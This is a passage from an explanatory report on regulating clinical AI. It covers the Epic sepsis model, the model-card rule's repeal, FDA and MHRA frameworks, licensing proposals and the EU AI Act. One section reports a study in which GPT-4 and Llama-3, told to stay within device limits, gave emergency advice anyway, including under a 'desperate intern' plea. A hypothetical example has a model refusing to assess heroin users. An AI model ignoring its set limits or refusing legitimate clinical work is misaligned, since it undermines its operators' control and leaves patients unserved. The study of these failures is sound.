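Part of that spread may come from how researchers count. The model rescores each patient repeatedly during a stay. Many studies evaluate it once per patient, for instance by the patient's highest score, while others evaluate every score separately. If each score had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm and the scores were independent, a patient who received 48 scores would have about a 38% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) of at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because real scores aren't independent; a patient who looks ill at noon usually still looks ill at one o'clock. But a vendor could still accurately advertise a 1% false-alarm rate per score while a nurse sees false alarms for a large share of patients.

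Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first was a regression model with the same fixed weights at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, to decide which past patients count as cases.

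The new version seems to be better at ranking patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The hospitals and definitions differed from those in the earlier tests, so some of the improvement may not be due to the new model. Performance varied a lot between institutions. Most important for the staff, the positive predictive value was low and the alert burden was high.

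A model with an AUC near 0.9 can still be a poor alarm, because many of its alerts will be false when few patients have the condition. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag 40 of the 50 cases, along with 95 of the 950 other patients, so about 70% of its alerts would be false. Staff who see that many false alarms may learn to dismiss the alerts.

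An intended-use statement would have required Epic, at a minimum, to name the patients and hospital settings it had evidence for, the definition of sepsis it used, and the score at which staff should act. A hospital could then have seen that its own patients or definition were different. That would have been a reason for caution, though the hospital couldn't have predicted from the statement alone how accurate the model would be for its patients.

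A hospital could have tested the sepsis model locally by running it in the background for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, then comparing its scores with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. It could have counted the cases the model caught, how many of those were not already being treated, and how many alerts each nurse would have received per shift. All the problems that Wong and colleagues reported would have shown up in this test, before the alerts affected any patient. The four-system study recommends local validation but notes that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without it.

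This advice matters more for the second version. Epic's software trains the model separately at each site, so hospitals with "the Epic sepsis model" no longer have the same model. Epic can state what the product is for and describe how the training works, but it can't give one accuracy figure that holds for every customer.

### A label for predictive software

A federal rule later required something close to an intended-use statement for tools like Epic's. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, reported that 96% of hospitals had certified software in 2021.

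Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 "source attributes", including who developed and funded the tool, which data the developer trained it on, how the developer validated it and will maintain it, and how well it performs. The HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists both the intended use and cautioned out-of-scope uses, which are uses the developer warns against. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks and publish information about how they did it. People often call the display of source attributes a "model card" or compare it to a nutrition label.

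ONC required the developer to disclose how well the tool performed but set no minimum, so a mediocre tool could comply as long as its card reported its performance accurately. The system depended on someone reading the card and acting on it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

A year later the office proposed to drop the model card requirement. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to a February letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026). *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven. But it still drops the model card requirement. Developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to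 date or meet the risk-management requirement for predictive tools, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The source-attribute requirement remains in the regulations until then. After that, a developer may still publish a model card, but the certification program won't require one.

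### Does anyone read the label?

One of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary on ONC's rule, accepts the point about clinicians but cites no usage figures for it.

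The claim that users rarely open the card is plausible, since a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has a patient to examine and little reason to look up where the training data came from. But "rarely" could mean one alert in ten or one in ten thousand, and those rates would support different conclusions. Record software can log each time a user opens a card, so vendors could settle the question by publishing the counts, broken down by the user's job.

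Clinicians at the bedside may have been the wrong people to watch. According to Nonalgorithmic, most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, safety and AI oversight. The original rule supports that argument because, under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" activate predictive tools. Those few people decide whether a whole hospital gets a sepsis alert. If one of them reads the card once and decides not to turn on an unsuitable model, the card has been useful, but a log of bedside clicks would not show it.

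That argument also lacks evidence, since nobody has shown how often such committees used the cards to reject or restrict a tool. Hospitals had less than two years to build the habit before ONC dropped the requirement. The evidence so far suggests that a card that software displays to busy clinicians is a weak safeguard by itself. Its value to the people who choose the software is plausible but unmeasured.

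The loss will affect small hospitals more than large ones. A large hospital can write the 31 attributes into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with each update. A small one may not have the bargaining power, or staff who can interpret the answers. Many predictive tools in record software are outside FDA review, so neither agency will require an intended-use statement for them.

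### Warnings and scope checks

If people don't read a limit, the maker can build it into the software as a scope check, as IDx did for image quality. The table compares written limits with software checks for some typical limits.

| Limit | What a written warning relies on | What a scope check could do | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Staff remember the age limit | Read the patient's age from the record and stop | A wrong or missing date of birth |
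| One model of camera | Staff use the right camera | Read the camera's name from the image file | A file that has lost this information |
| Not for patients with symptoms | Staff ask about symptoms | Require an answer before each test | A symptom the patient doesn't report |
| Patients like those in the study | The hospital compares the two groups | Flag patients whose data look unusual | A difference that the data don't record |
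| A clinician makes the decision | The clinician thinks independently | Ask for the clinician's opinion before showing the advice | An opinion entered without thought |

The checks are strongest near the top of the table, where software can read the relevant fact directly. Further down, the software has to infer whether the limit applies or ask a person, and a hurried person can enter a wrong answer. No check inside one product can detect that the disease is less common among a hospital's patients than it was among the trial's patients, since that is a fact about the whole group. Someone has to monitor results over time to detect this.

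A scope check can let through a case it should have stopped, or stop a case it should have let through. Diagnostic tests make the same two kinds of mistake, so a maker could report the check's sensitivity and specificity as it would for a diagnostic test. Without these figures, a claim that a product "detects out-of-scope requests" is incomplete, as a claim about a retinal test would be without its accuracy.

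Even a check that works as designed can harm a patient if people take a missing result as reassurance. Both the IDx-DR trial and the selective-prediction experiment pointed to this danger.

Passing the case to a person is safer in principle, but it adds work and delay. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments, and clinicians review the requests that the AI doesn't approve. This AI decides on payment rather than diagnosis. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the total to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's description of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI held back (22 of every 38).

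Some of those reversals may reflect new information from the requesting doctor, so the AI wasn't necessarily wrong each time. The figures also leave out how many of the automatic approvals a clinician would have refused. But by the clinicians' own standard, more than half of the held requests would have been wrongly refused without the handoff. The handoff also had a drawback, since in the pilot's first three months Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, partly over late decisions.

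The companies earn part of their fee from the savings on refused requests, which gives them a reason to refuse too many. A chatbot developer has the opposite incentive, because a user who gets a refusal may go to a competitor. Both therefore have a financial interest in where they set the threshold for a scope check. That is a reason to have someone else measure how often the check wrongly stops a case and how often it wrongly lets one through, and to keep a record of each case it stops and what happened afterwards.

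## Why one statement cannot cover a general-purpose model

A scope check compares each case with limits written in advance. IDx could write limits for its retinal software because the software accepts one kind of input and returns one of a few fixed results. A general-purpose model accepts anything a person can type, and may answer the same question differently next time. Reviewers have traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's view that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

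### How a product acquires new uses

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's records and asks questions during the consultation. The maker's intended-use statement limits the tool to patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer, and excludes emergency care. One doctor asks for a report on signs of cancer, as the maker intended. Another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess, which requires it to weigh cancer against an abscess and empyema (pus around the lung). The second doctor is now using the same software as a tool for lung disease in general, a use for which nobody has tested it.

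Doctors use ordinary devices off-label too, but they can't get an opinion on glaucoma from IDx-DR, because the software has no such output. With a language model, a doctor can get an answer outside the intended use just by rewording the question. That answer looks just like the answer to a tested question, so the doctor may not notice that the intended-use statement no longer applies.

A conversation can move outside the stated use just as easily. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what hemoglobin is, then types in her own result, then asks whether she should take iron tablets and how many. The chatbot's answers go from textbook information to treatment advice without any single message marking the change.

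The answers also vary. *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* collects reports of models giving different answers to identical questions. A maker can reduce this variation by controlling the model's randomness, but patients will still phrase the same worry in many ways.

Updates add another difficulty. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says that changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the sources the model searches or the guardrails could alter a product's behavior after launch. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* says that under EU and UK device rules, makers are expected to assess and validate updates before releasing them. A device maker can do that for its own prompts, but not easily for a model that another company revises on its own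 schedule. It also can't describe those revisions in a predetermined change control plan if it doesn't know what they will be.

Wang and colleagues explain why general-purpose models are harder to test well than task-specific systems. A test of a task-specific system has an obvious target, covers a known range of inputs, and gives other testers the same result. General-purpose models have no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

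Onitiu and colleagues want makers to derive the intended use from the users, tasks and hazards that a model's abilities make likely. This finds risks better than starting with an intended-use statement about lung cancer, but it gives the maker a long list of uses, each of which needs evidence.

### How many cases a claim needs

The amount of evidence is easy to estimate in the most favorable case, where a model makes no mistakes in testing. If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

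(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer that wants to claim a failure rate under 1% needs about 300 cases with no failures, or about 475 with one failure.

To make that claim separately for 20 tasks, ten patient groups and five kinds of user, such as patients, relatives, nurses, general practitioners and specialists, the developer would need 300 cases for each of 1,000 combinations, or 300,000 in total. Even then, if every combination really had a 1% failure rate, about 49 of the 1,000 would get through their 300 cases without a failure by chance. The developer would need nearly 1,000 cases per combination to be 95% confident that all 1,000 had failure rates under 1%.

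| Claim | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is under 1% on average, for a given mix of uses | 300 |
| It is under 1% in each of 1,000 combinations, taken one at a time | 300,000 |
| It is under 1% in all 1,000 combinations at once | About 985,000 |

If a clinician spent five minutes marking each answer, 300,000 answers would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work, and a major update could mean starting again. Another language model could do most of the marking, with clinicians checking a sample. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA seems open to this if the marking model is independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Marking time alone may therefore not rule out testing on this scale. Finding 300 real patients for each combination, with answers that experts agree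 on, is harder. Being sure that the list is complete is harder still, since twenty tasks is very few for a chatbot.

Pooling the evidence can reduce the number of cases needed. If the developer draws 300 cases at random from actual use and finds no failures, it can fairly claim an average failure rate under 1% for that mix of uses. But if the 1,000 combinations were equally common, the model could fail every time in ten of them and still have an overall failure rate of 1%. A random sample of 300 would contain no cases from a given combination about 74% of the time.

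Pooling groups makes sense when failures have the same cause in all of them. A model that converts a glucose reading from one unit to another does the same arithmetic for a child as for an adult, so a developer could combine the two groups after a smaller check that their results are similar. The developer shouldn't combine them for drug doses, which depend on weight and kidney function. If "failure" includes the user doing the wrong thing afterwards, the developer also shouldn't assume that an explanation a cardiologist understands is safe for a patient.

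The cases must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one patient's history show how stable the model's answers are, but they describe only one patient. Evidence from last month's version can count toward this month's only if the developer has reason to think the update didn't affect the task.

A 1% failure rate isn't necessarily low, either. Participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that a low error rate before launch can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week asked one question, a 1% failure rate would mean three million bad answers.

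### Instructing a model to stay within its limits

A developer that can't test every use might try to prevent most of them, most easily by telling the model what it may not do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tried this with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA hadn't authorized it, and that it therefore had to support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. They also warned each model against giving a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

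Each model then got a question about preventive care, followed by one about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, the researchers posed as a "desperate intern" pleading for help. They ran every scenario five times, then repeated the experiment with 48 examples of device and non-device software from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table shows how often the models gave the kind of specific advice that would make software a device.

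| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, with either set of instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, short instructions | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, instructions with 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, short instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, instructions with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The zeros for Llama-3 refer only to its final text. In four preventive-care answers, it began to give device-like advice, then replaced the advice within moments with an apology for not being able to help. This looks like a scope check that took effect after the user had a chance to read the advice.

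The 48 examples made no difference to the overall rates in emergencies. The models gave device-like advice without the plea, and in three of the four comparisons they gave less of it after the plea. Each percentage comes from only 25 answers about the same five emergencies, so the smaller differences may mean little. Developers have since replaced both models, and the researchers didn't test controls stronger than instructions. Still, GPT-4 broke a rule in all 25 answers, so that rule didn't work as a limit.

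Breaking the rule was often medically right. GPT-4 recommended naloxone for the opioid overdose and epinephrine for anaphylaxis, two drugs that bystanders can give and that can save a life. Some other advice, such as intravenous antibiotics for sepsis, was suitable only for trained clinicians. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the suggestions clinically appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with their table of sample answers, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin, which treats neither condition, for both the overdose and anaphylaxis.

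The experiment therefore measured whether the models stayed within a legal boundary, not whether they gave good advice. A model that followed its instructions might not have recommended naloxone for a dying patient. Anyone who writes "not for emergencies" into a chatbot's intended-use statement also has to decide what the chatbot should do in an emergency.

### TORTUS and Numan at the boundary

The MHRA worked through similar problems with two real products at its workshop on February 5, 2026. The workshop was part of AI Airlock, a program in which the agency examines AI products together with their makers. The published account records the participants' views and is not UK policy.

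Participants thought TORTUS, the note-writing program, would probably move out of the lowest-risk class if it went from documenting a consultation to supporting a diagnosis or clinical decision. They found it hard to say exactly where documentation ends. Recording that a patient gets chest pain on the stairs is documentation, but if the software adds that this suggests angina when the doctor hasn't said so, it has started to diagnose. Yet even a good summary requires some judgment about what matters, because leaving out an allergy is much worse than leaving out a holiday.

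The participants also worried that accuracy would lead people to check less carefully. A doctor who finds no mistakes in a hundred notes may stop reading them and miss a mistake in the next one. Closer links to patients' electronic records would make such an error more serious.

For Numan, the earlier question is whether its health coach is a medical device at all, since its planned explanations of blood tests could make it one. Whether advice is medical depends on context as much as content. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but participants felt that it could become medical advice when the customer is taking obesity medication. They also couldn't tell from the current rules whether telling someone they are anemic, rather than that they have low iron, counts as direct diagnosis.

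They relied heavily on phrasing. In their view, "You have this disease" was likely to make a product a device, while "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user and wasn't medical advice. This is a weak basis for the distinction, because a frightened user may act the same way on either sentence, and a developer could switch between them without making the model any more accurate. The MHRA's own summary of the existing rules is stricter, since even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis for lay users.

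Participants agreed that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, because whether a product is a device should depend on what it actually does and the harm it could cause. Lay users may not know what a product has been validated for, or notice when it goes beyond that. Such warnings are also becoming rare. A study reported by eMarketer found a medical disclaimer in 26% of AI outputs in 2022 and 1% in 2025, not counting simple advice to see a doctor.

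So the workshop favored technical guardrails, such as limiting answers to a defined set of uses or switching off diagnosis in products that aren't for clinicians. That raised a worry that users would switch to less safe products. If Nu declines to interpret a blood test, a customer can paste the same numbers into a general-purpose chatbot, which may have no such limits and which nobody has validated for that question.

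Participants strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. The MHRA would have trouble enforcing that against products that aren't medical devices, and makers of restricted products, two of which took part, would benefit commercially. People with no doctor to ask would lose answers that are often useful. It is plausible that users switch to unregulated models when a restricted product refuses them, but the published account includes no figures on how many do. Makers of restricted products could find out by following up with users whose requests they decline.

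### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that explores another way to describe what a product does. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to implement these ideas. Formal guidance could be years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

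The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. One axis is what the function does, which may be to give information, direct the user toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Innolitics describes some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high, although both outputs are text. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

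The FDA uses "directiveness" to mean how strongly an output steers the user toward an action. Hall Render explains that the agency treats it as a matter of degree. An output becomes more directive as it gets more specific and more personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. So "You may have this disease" could be quite directive. The FDA's approach is better than the workshop's because it is harder to evade by rewording.

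The agency would also look at where a conversation is likely to go, so a chatbot that starts with general facts and tends to end with instructions wouldn't count as informational. The same output can also be riskier for users who are less able to check it, such as patients compared with doctors, or generalists compared with specialists. For advice on seeking care, the FDA counts unnecessary referrals as errors as well as missed ones, because a tool that sends everyone to the emergency department causes anxiety and unnecessary treatment, and people eventually stop believing it.

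The grid is attractive for general-purpose models because the developer wouldn't need to name every disease. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis structure but recommends refinements. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes.

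A chatbot that answers everything is also hard to place on the grid. "Should I worry about this rash?" belongs near the bottom if the cause is poison ivy and near the top if it is meningitis, and the developer can't know which when it files the paperwork. The developer could accept the highest placement for the whole product, but then a system that mostly handles trivial questions would need the heaviest testing. Or it could build a check that recognizes dangerous conversations and treats them differently, but then the product's safety would depend on how often the check misses one.

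### Testing competence instead of uses

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify, to decide whether a product is good enough. Examiners test a medical student on a sample of knowledge and skills rather than on every patient she might meet, and supervisors then watch her work.

The equivalent for a device would begin with benchmarks, reusable sets of test cases. Innolitics lists ten elements they might cover, including recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, asking useful follow-up questions and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Another is staying in scope, which testers would check by trying to push the product outside its limits with hostile prompts, emotional appeals and long conversations, much as Weissman and colleagues did with their intern. Refusing too much would also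 count as a failure.

Clinical confirmation would follow, because a product that does well on test cases may do badly with real users. The options range from running the product on old patient records to a prospective study. In between are "shadow deployment", where the product runs during real care but nobody sees its answers, and conversations with actors trained to play patients. The amount of evidence needed would depend on the risk. The FDA would assess the finished product that users see, so a good score for the underlying model wouldn't be enough. The law firm WSGR points out that prompts, guardrails and the interface can all change how a product performs.

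The FDA also asks what such a product should be compared with. The comparison might be with a panel of qualified clinicians, or with the care a patient would otherwise get, which could be a long wait or nothing. A chatbot that is worse than a good doctor could still help someone who can't see one, but a developer shouldn't use a comparison with delayed or no care to sell it to people who can.

In the earlier calculation, competency testing is a form of pooling. It reduces the number of cases by assuming that skill on the tested tasks carries over to untested ones. Long experience supports that assumption for doctors, and a doctor can usually tell when a case is beyond her skill. A language model may answer difficult exam questions and then fail on an ordinary patient whose history doesn't resemble a textbook case, a concern Onitiu and colleagues raise about models tuned on such questions.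 A device maker could test the assumption by leaving some tasks out of the benchmark and checking whether the scores predict the model's performance on them. If they don't, a high score is evidence of skill only on the tasks in the benchmark.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how to specify what a product must do when its outputs vary and its behavior may keep changing. Device makers need this specification first because they derive their pass marks from it. Lenz also expects choosing sample sizes to be difficult, and the FDA has asked for advice on them.

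The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers would rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after updates, and independent clinicians would review samples of real conversations. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work to device makers, strongly favors the trade because a study before launch covers only one version of a product, which is a serious limitation for software that changes often. But some patients would receive bad advice before anyone detected the problem. A chatbot's developer also seldom learns what happened to a user after the conversation, so monitoring may show that an answer looked reasonable without showing that the patient recovered. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered this sort of trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

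### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) take the comparison with doctors further in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposing to license clinical AI in roughly the way governments license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The table compares their plan with the FDA's ideas, using the summary in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*

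| Stage | Human clinician | FDA discussion paper | Licensing proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Degree and national board exams | Benchmarks for the finished device | National exams for defined competencies |
| Supervised practice | Clinical training | Clinical confirmation, scaled to risk | A pilot at an accredited health system |
| Limits | Scope of practice | The device's intended use | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
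| Later checks | Continuing education and assessments | Repeat benchmarks and reviews of real outputs | Exams repeated every year, with performance reports |
| Discipline | A state board can suspend or revoke a license | The FDA's ordinary powers over devices | A board can require fixes, impose probation or revoke the license |

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a related plan in April 2026 for AI that works with little or no supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how the plan might work at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. After that, it might get a license to take histories and recommend next steps at that clinic, but not to prescribe without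 a clinician. It would have to renew the license every year or two. Congress would create a federal office to run the system.

A license of this kind has advantages over a product label. It is designed for a holder who will meet unfamiliar cases, and it requires the holder to hand over any case outside the permitted scope. A board could also respond to complaints in stages. Bressman and colleagues want a public database of disciplined models that hospitals could consult.

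But the license still has to list uses. Its approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy make up most of an intended-use statement, in broader terms. Bergman's clinic would get a license for certain work in a certain place, so the same model would need further evidence for a children's hospital. The calculation about combinations still applies, though the license might need fewer of them.

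Models also differ from people in ways that affect safety. Doctors who passed the same exam make different mistakes, so one doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients. Every copy of a model can share the same blind spot, so a model used in a thousand clinics could repeat an error in all of them at once. A model can also change more suddenly than a doctor, because an update can alter it the day after its annual exam. A licensing board would have to require a new exam after each significant update, and would need someone to decide which updates are significant.

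Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility, but they expect that some central body would still have to assess a model's particular dangers before anyone used it. They also doubt that anyone could readily develop the kind of expertise in judging AI that medical boards have in judging doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that the FDA's milder version has already raised legal doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

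For now, the surest way to sell a medical product that contains a language model is to give it a narrow use. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The patient has a conversation with the software, but a fixed protocol determines the clinical decisions, so the maker can write an ordinary intended-use statement and test the product against it. That statement covers only UpDoc, so a patient can't use it to predict what the same kind of model will do in a general chatbot.

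Rittenberg and colleagues also consider liability unresolved. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the AI has a restricted license or does higher-risk work, and developers would become liable as it gains autonomy. A doctor's license belongs to one person, who can lose it, but a clinical AI may be the work of several companies, as Penn LDI notes. A board that wanted to discipline the AI would first have to decide which company held the license.

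## How regulators could bind the model developer

Suppose a device maker sells software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The software sends each patient's notes and test results to a general-purpose model, trained and run by another company, which returns a risk level with a written explanation. The model developer then tightens its rules about illegal drugs. The updated model declines to assess some patients who inject heroin, a group at high risk of serious infection, and a nurse gets no warning about one of them. The device maker hadn't heard about the update, and the hospital had never dealt with the model developer.

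In both the EU and the United States, regulators would turn to the device maker first. EU law also gives the model developer duties, though some won't apply to medical products until 2028. The FDA has only suggested a way for developers to volunteer information.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Here that is the device maker. For regulated products, one condition for high-risk status in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) is that the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. EU device law generally requires one for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the sepsis software would be high-risk.

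Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Regulators look for it in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, statements and technical documentation. EU device law defines the term similarly, so a device maker could probably write one statement to satisfy both. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) ask for a description that leaves no ambiguity about the system's scope. A provider that intends the system for several contexts should describe them all.

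The Act distinguishes models from systems. The sepsis software is a system, and so is a general chatbot, because people can use either directly. The model that the device maker rents is a component. Many developers supply both models and systems and have different duties for each.

### What a developer must tell companies that build on its model

Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models whether or not anyone uses the models in medicine. A developer must give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. It must keep this information up to date, but it may protect its trade secrets. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act:

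- the tasks the model is intended to perform, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy and the license
- the release date and how the developer distributes the model
- the architecture and the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts)
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build the model into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned them

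The annex's entry on intended tasks is the closest equivalent in EU law to an intended-use statement for a model. But a developer could fill it in with "answering questions and summarizing text". The annex doesn't require developers to describe patients, users or settings, or to report error rates. ONC's model card for hospital software, which the agency is now dropping, did at least require performance figures.

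The maker of the sepsis software would therefore learn how long a patient's record could be, but might not learn that the model would decline to discuss some patients. If the developer knew about these refusals and left them out of the documents, it may have broken the general duty to explain the model's limitations. If it didn't know, the documents could be complete and still not help the software maker. Article 53 also doesn't require developers to warn their customers before updating a model.

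Developers that release a model openly under a free license don't have to supply these documents, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the Act. A device maker that downloads a smaller open model may have to find out its limits itself.

The Commission enforces Article 53 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A device maker that gets poor documents can complain to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Patients can't easily use Article 53, because it gives them no right to see the documents.

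### When a company changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties for another company's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. If a software firm bought a general office assistant, configured it to detect sepsis and sold it to hospitals, the firm would replace the original provider as the provider of that version.

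The original provider must still help the new provider. In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the Act and specifies what this help includes. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, report known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

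The maker of the sepsis software relies on a different paragraph, Article 25(4), because it didn't take over a finished system. This paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose components go into it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the list of components, which makes it clear that a model developer is covered.

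This may be the most useful duty for a device maker. For example, the provider of a high-risk system has to meet standards for its training data, but a company that rents a model knows little about the data behind it. An agreement could also cover matters that Annex XII omits, such as notice of updates or the right to stay on an older version. The AI Office may recommend voluntary template terms. But the Act doesn't set the price, and a small device maker may have little influence over a developer with millions of other customers.

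The amended paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even open ones. Read literally, it requires a device maker that downloads an open general-purpose model to have a written agreement with the model's developer, who may not know that the device maker exists.

### Can a developer exclude high-risk uses?

A developer might try to avoid all this by banning medical use in its terms, but lawyers disagreed about whether that would work. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes both sides. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thought that providers of general-purpose systems could argue that failing to prevent a high-risk use is different from designing a system for it. Regulators might reply that a provider whose policy allows a high-risk use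 has accepted it as part of the system's purpose. Some providers had already begun to ban such uses in their licenses.

Developers could also argue that users define a general-purpose system's intended purpose by choosing what it does (DLA Piper, 2026). On this view, a hospital that used a general chatbot to look for sepsis could itself become the provider.

The European Commission's draft, published in May 2026, gives developers less room. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those high-risk uses, especially feasible and reasonably foreseeable ones. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Suppose a developer's terms forbid diagnosis, but its launch video shows a doctor asking the chatbot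 about a scan. Under the draft, the video could outweigh the terms, much as WHOOP's colored dial outweighed its disclaimers in the FDA's view.

The guidelines are not binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They may also have less effect in medicine than in other fields. The Act lists some uses as high-risk directly, including screening job applicants, and a general chatbot could fall under one of those entries through its marketing alone. The list also includes triage of emergency patients, but most medical systems become high-risk only if device law covers them and they need an outside assessment. For those other medical uses, a regulator would also have to show that the chatbot is a medical device, and *Brain Products* makes that hard when the manufacturer claims no medical purpose.

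An exclusion has a different effect on each of the developer's duties:

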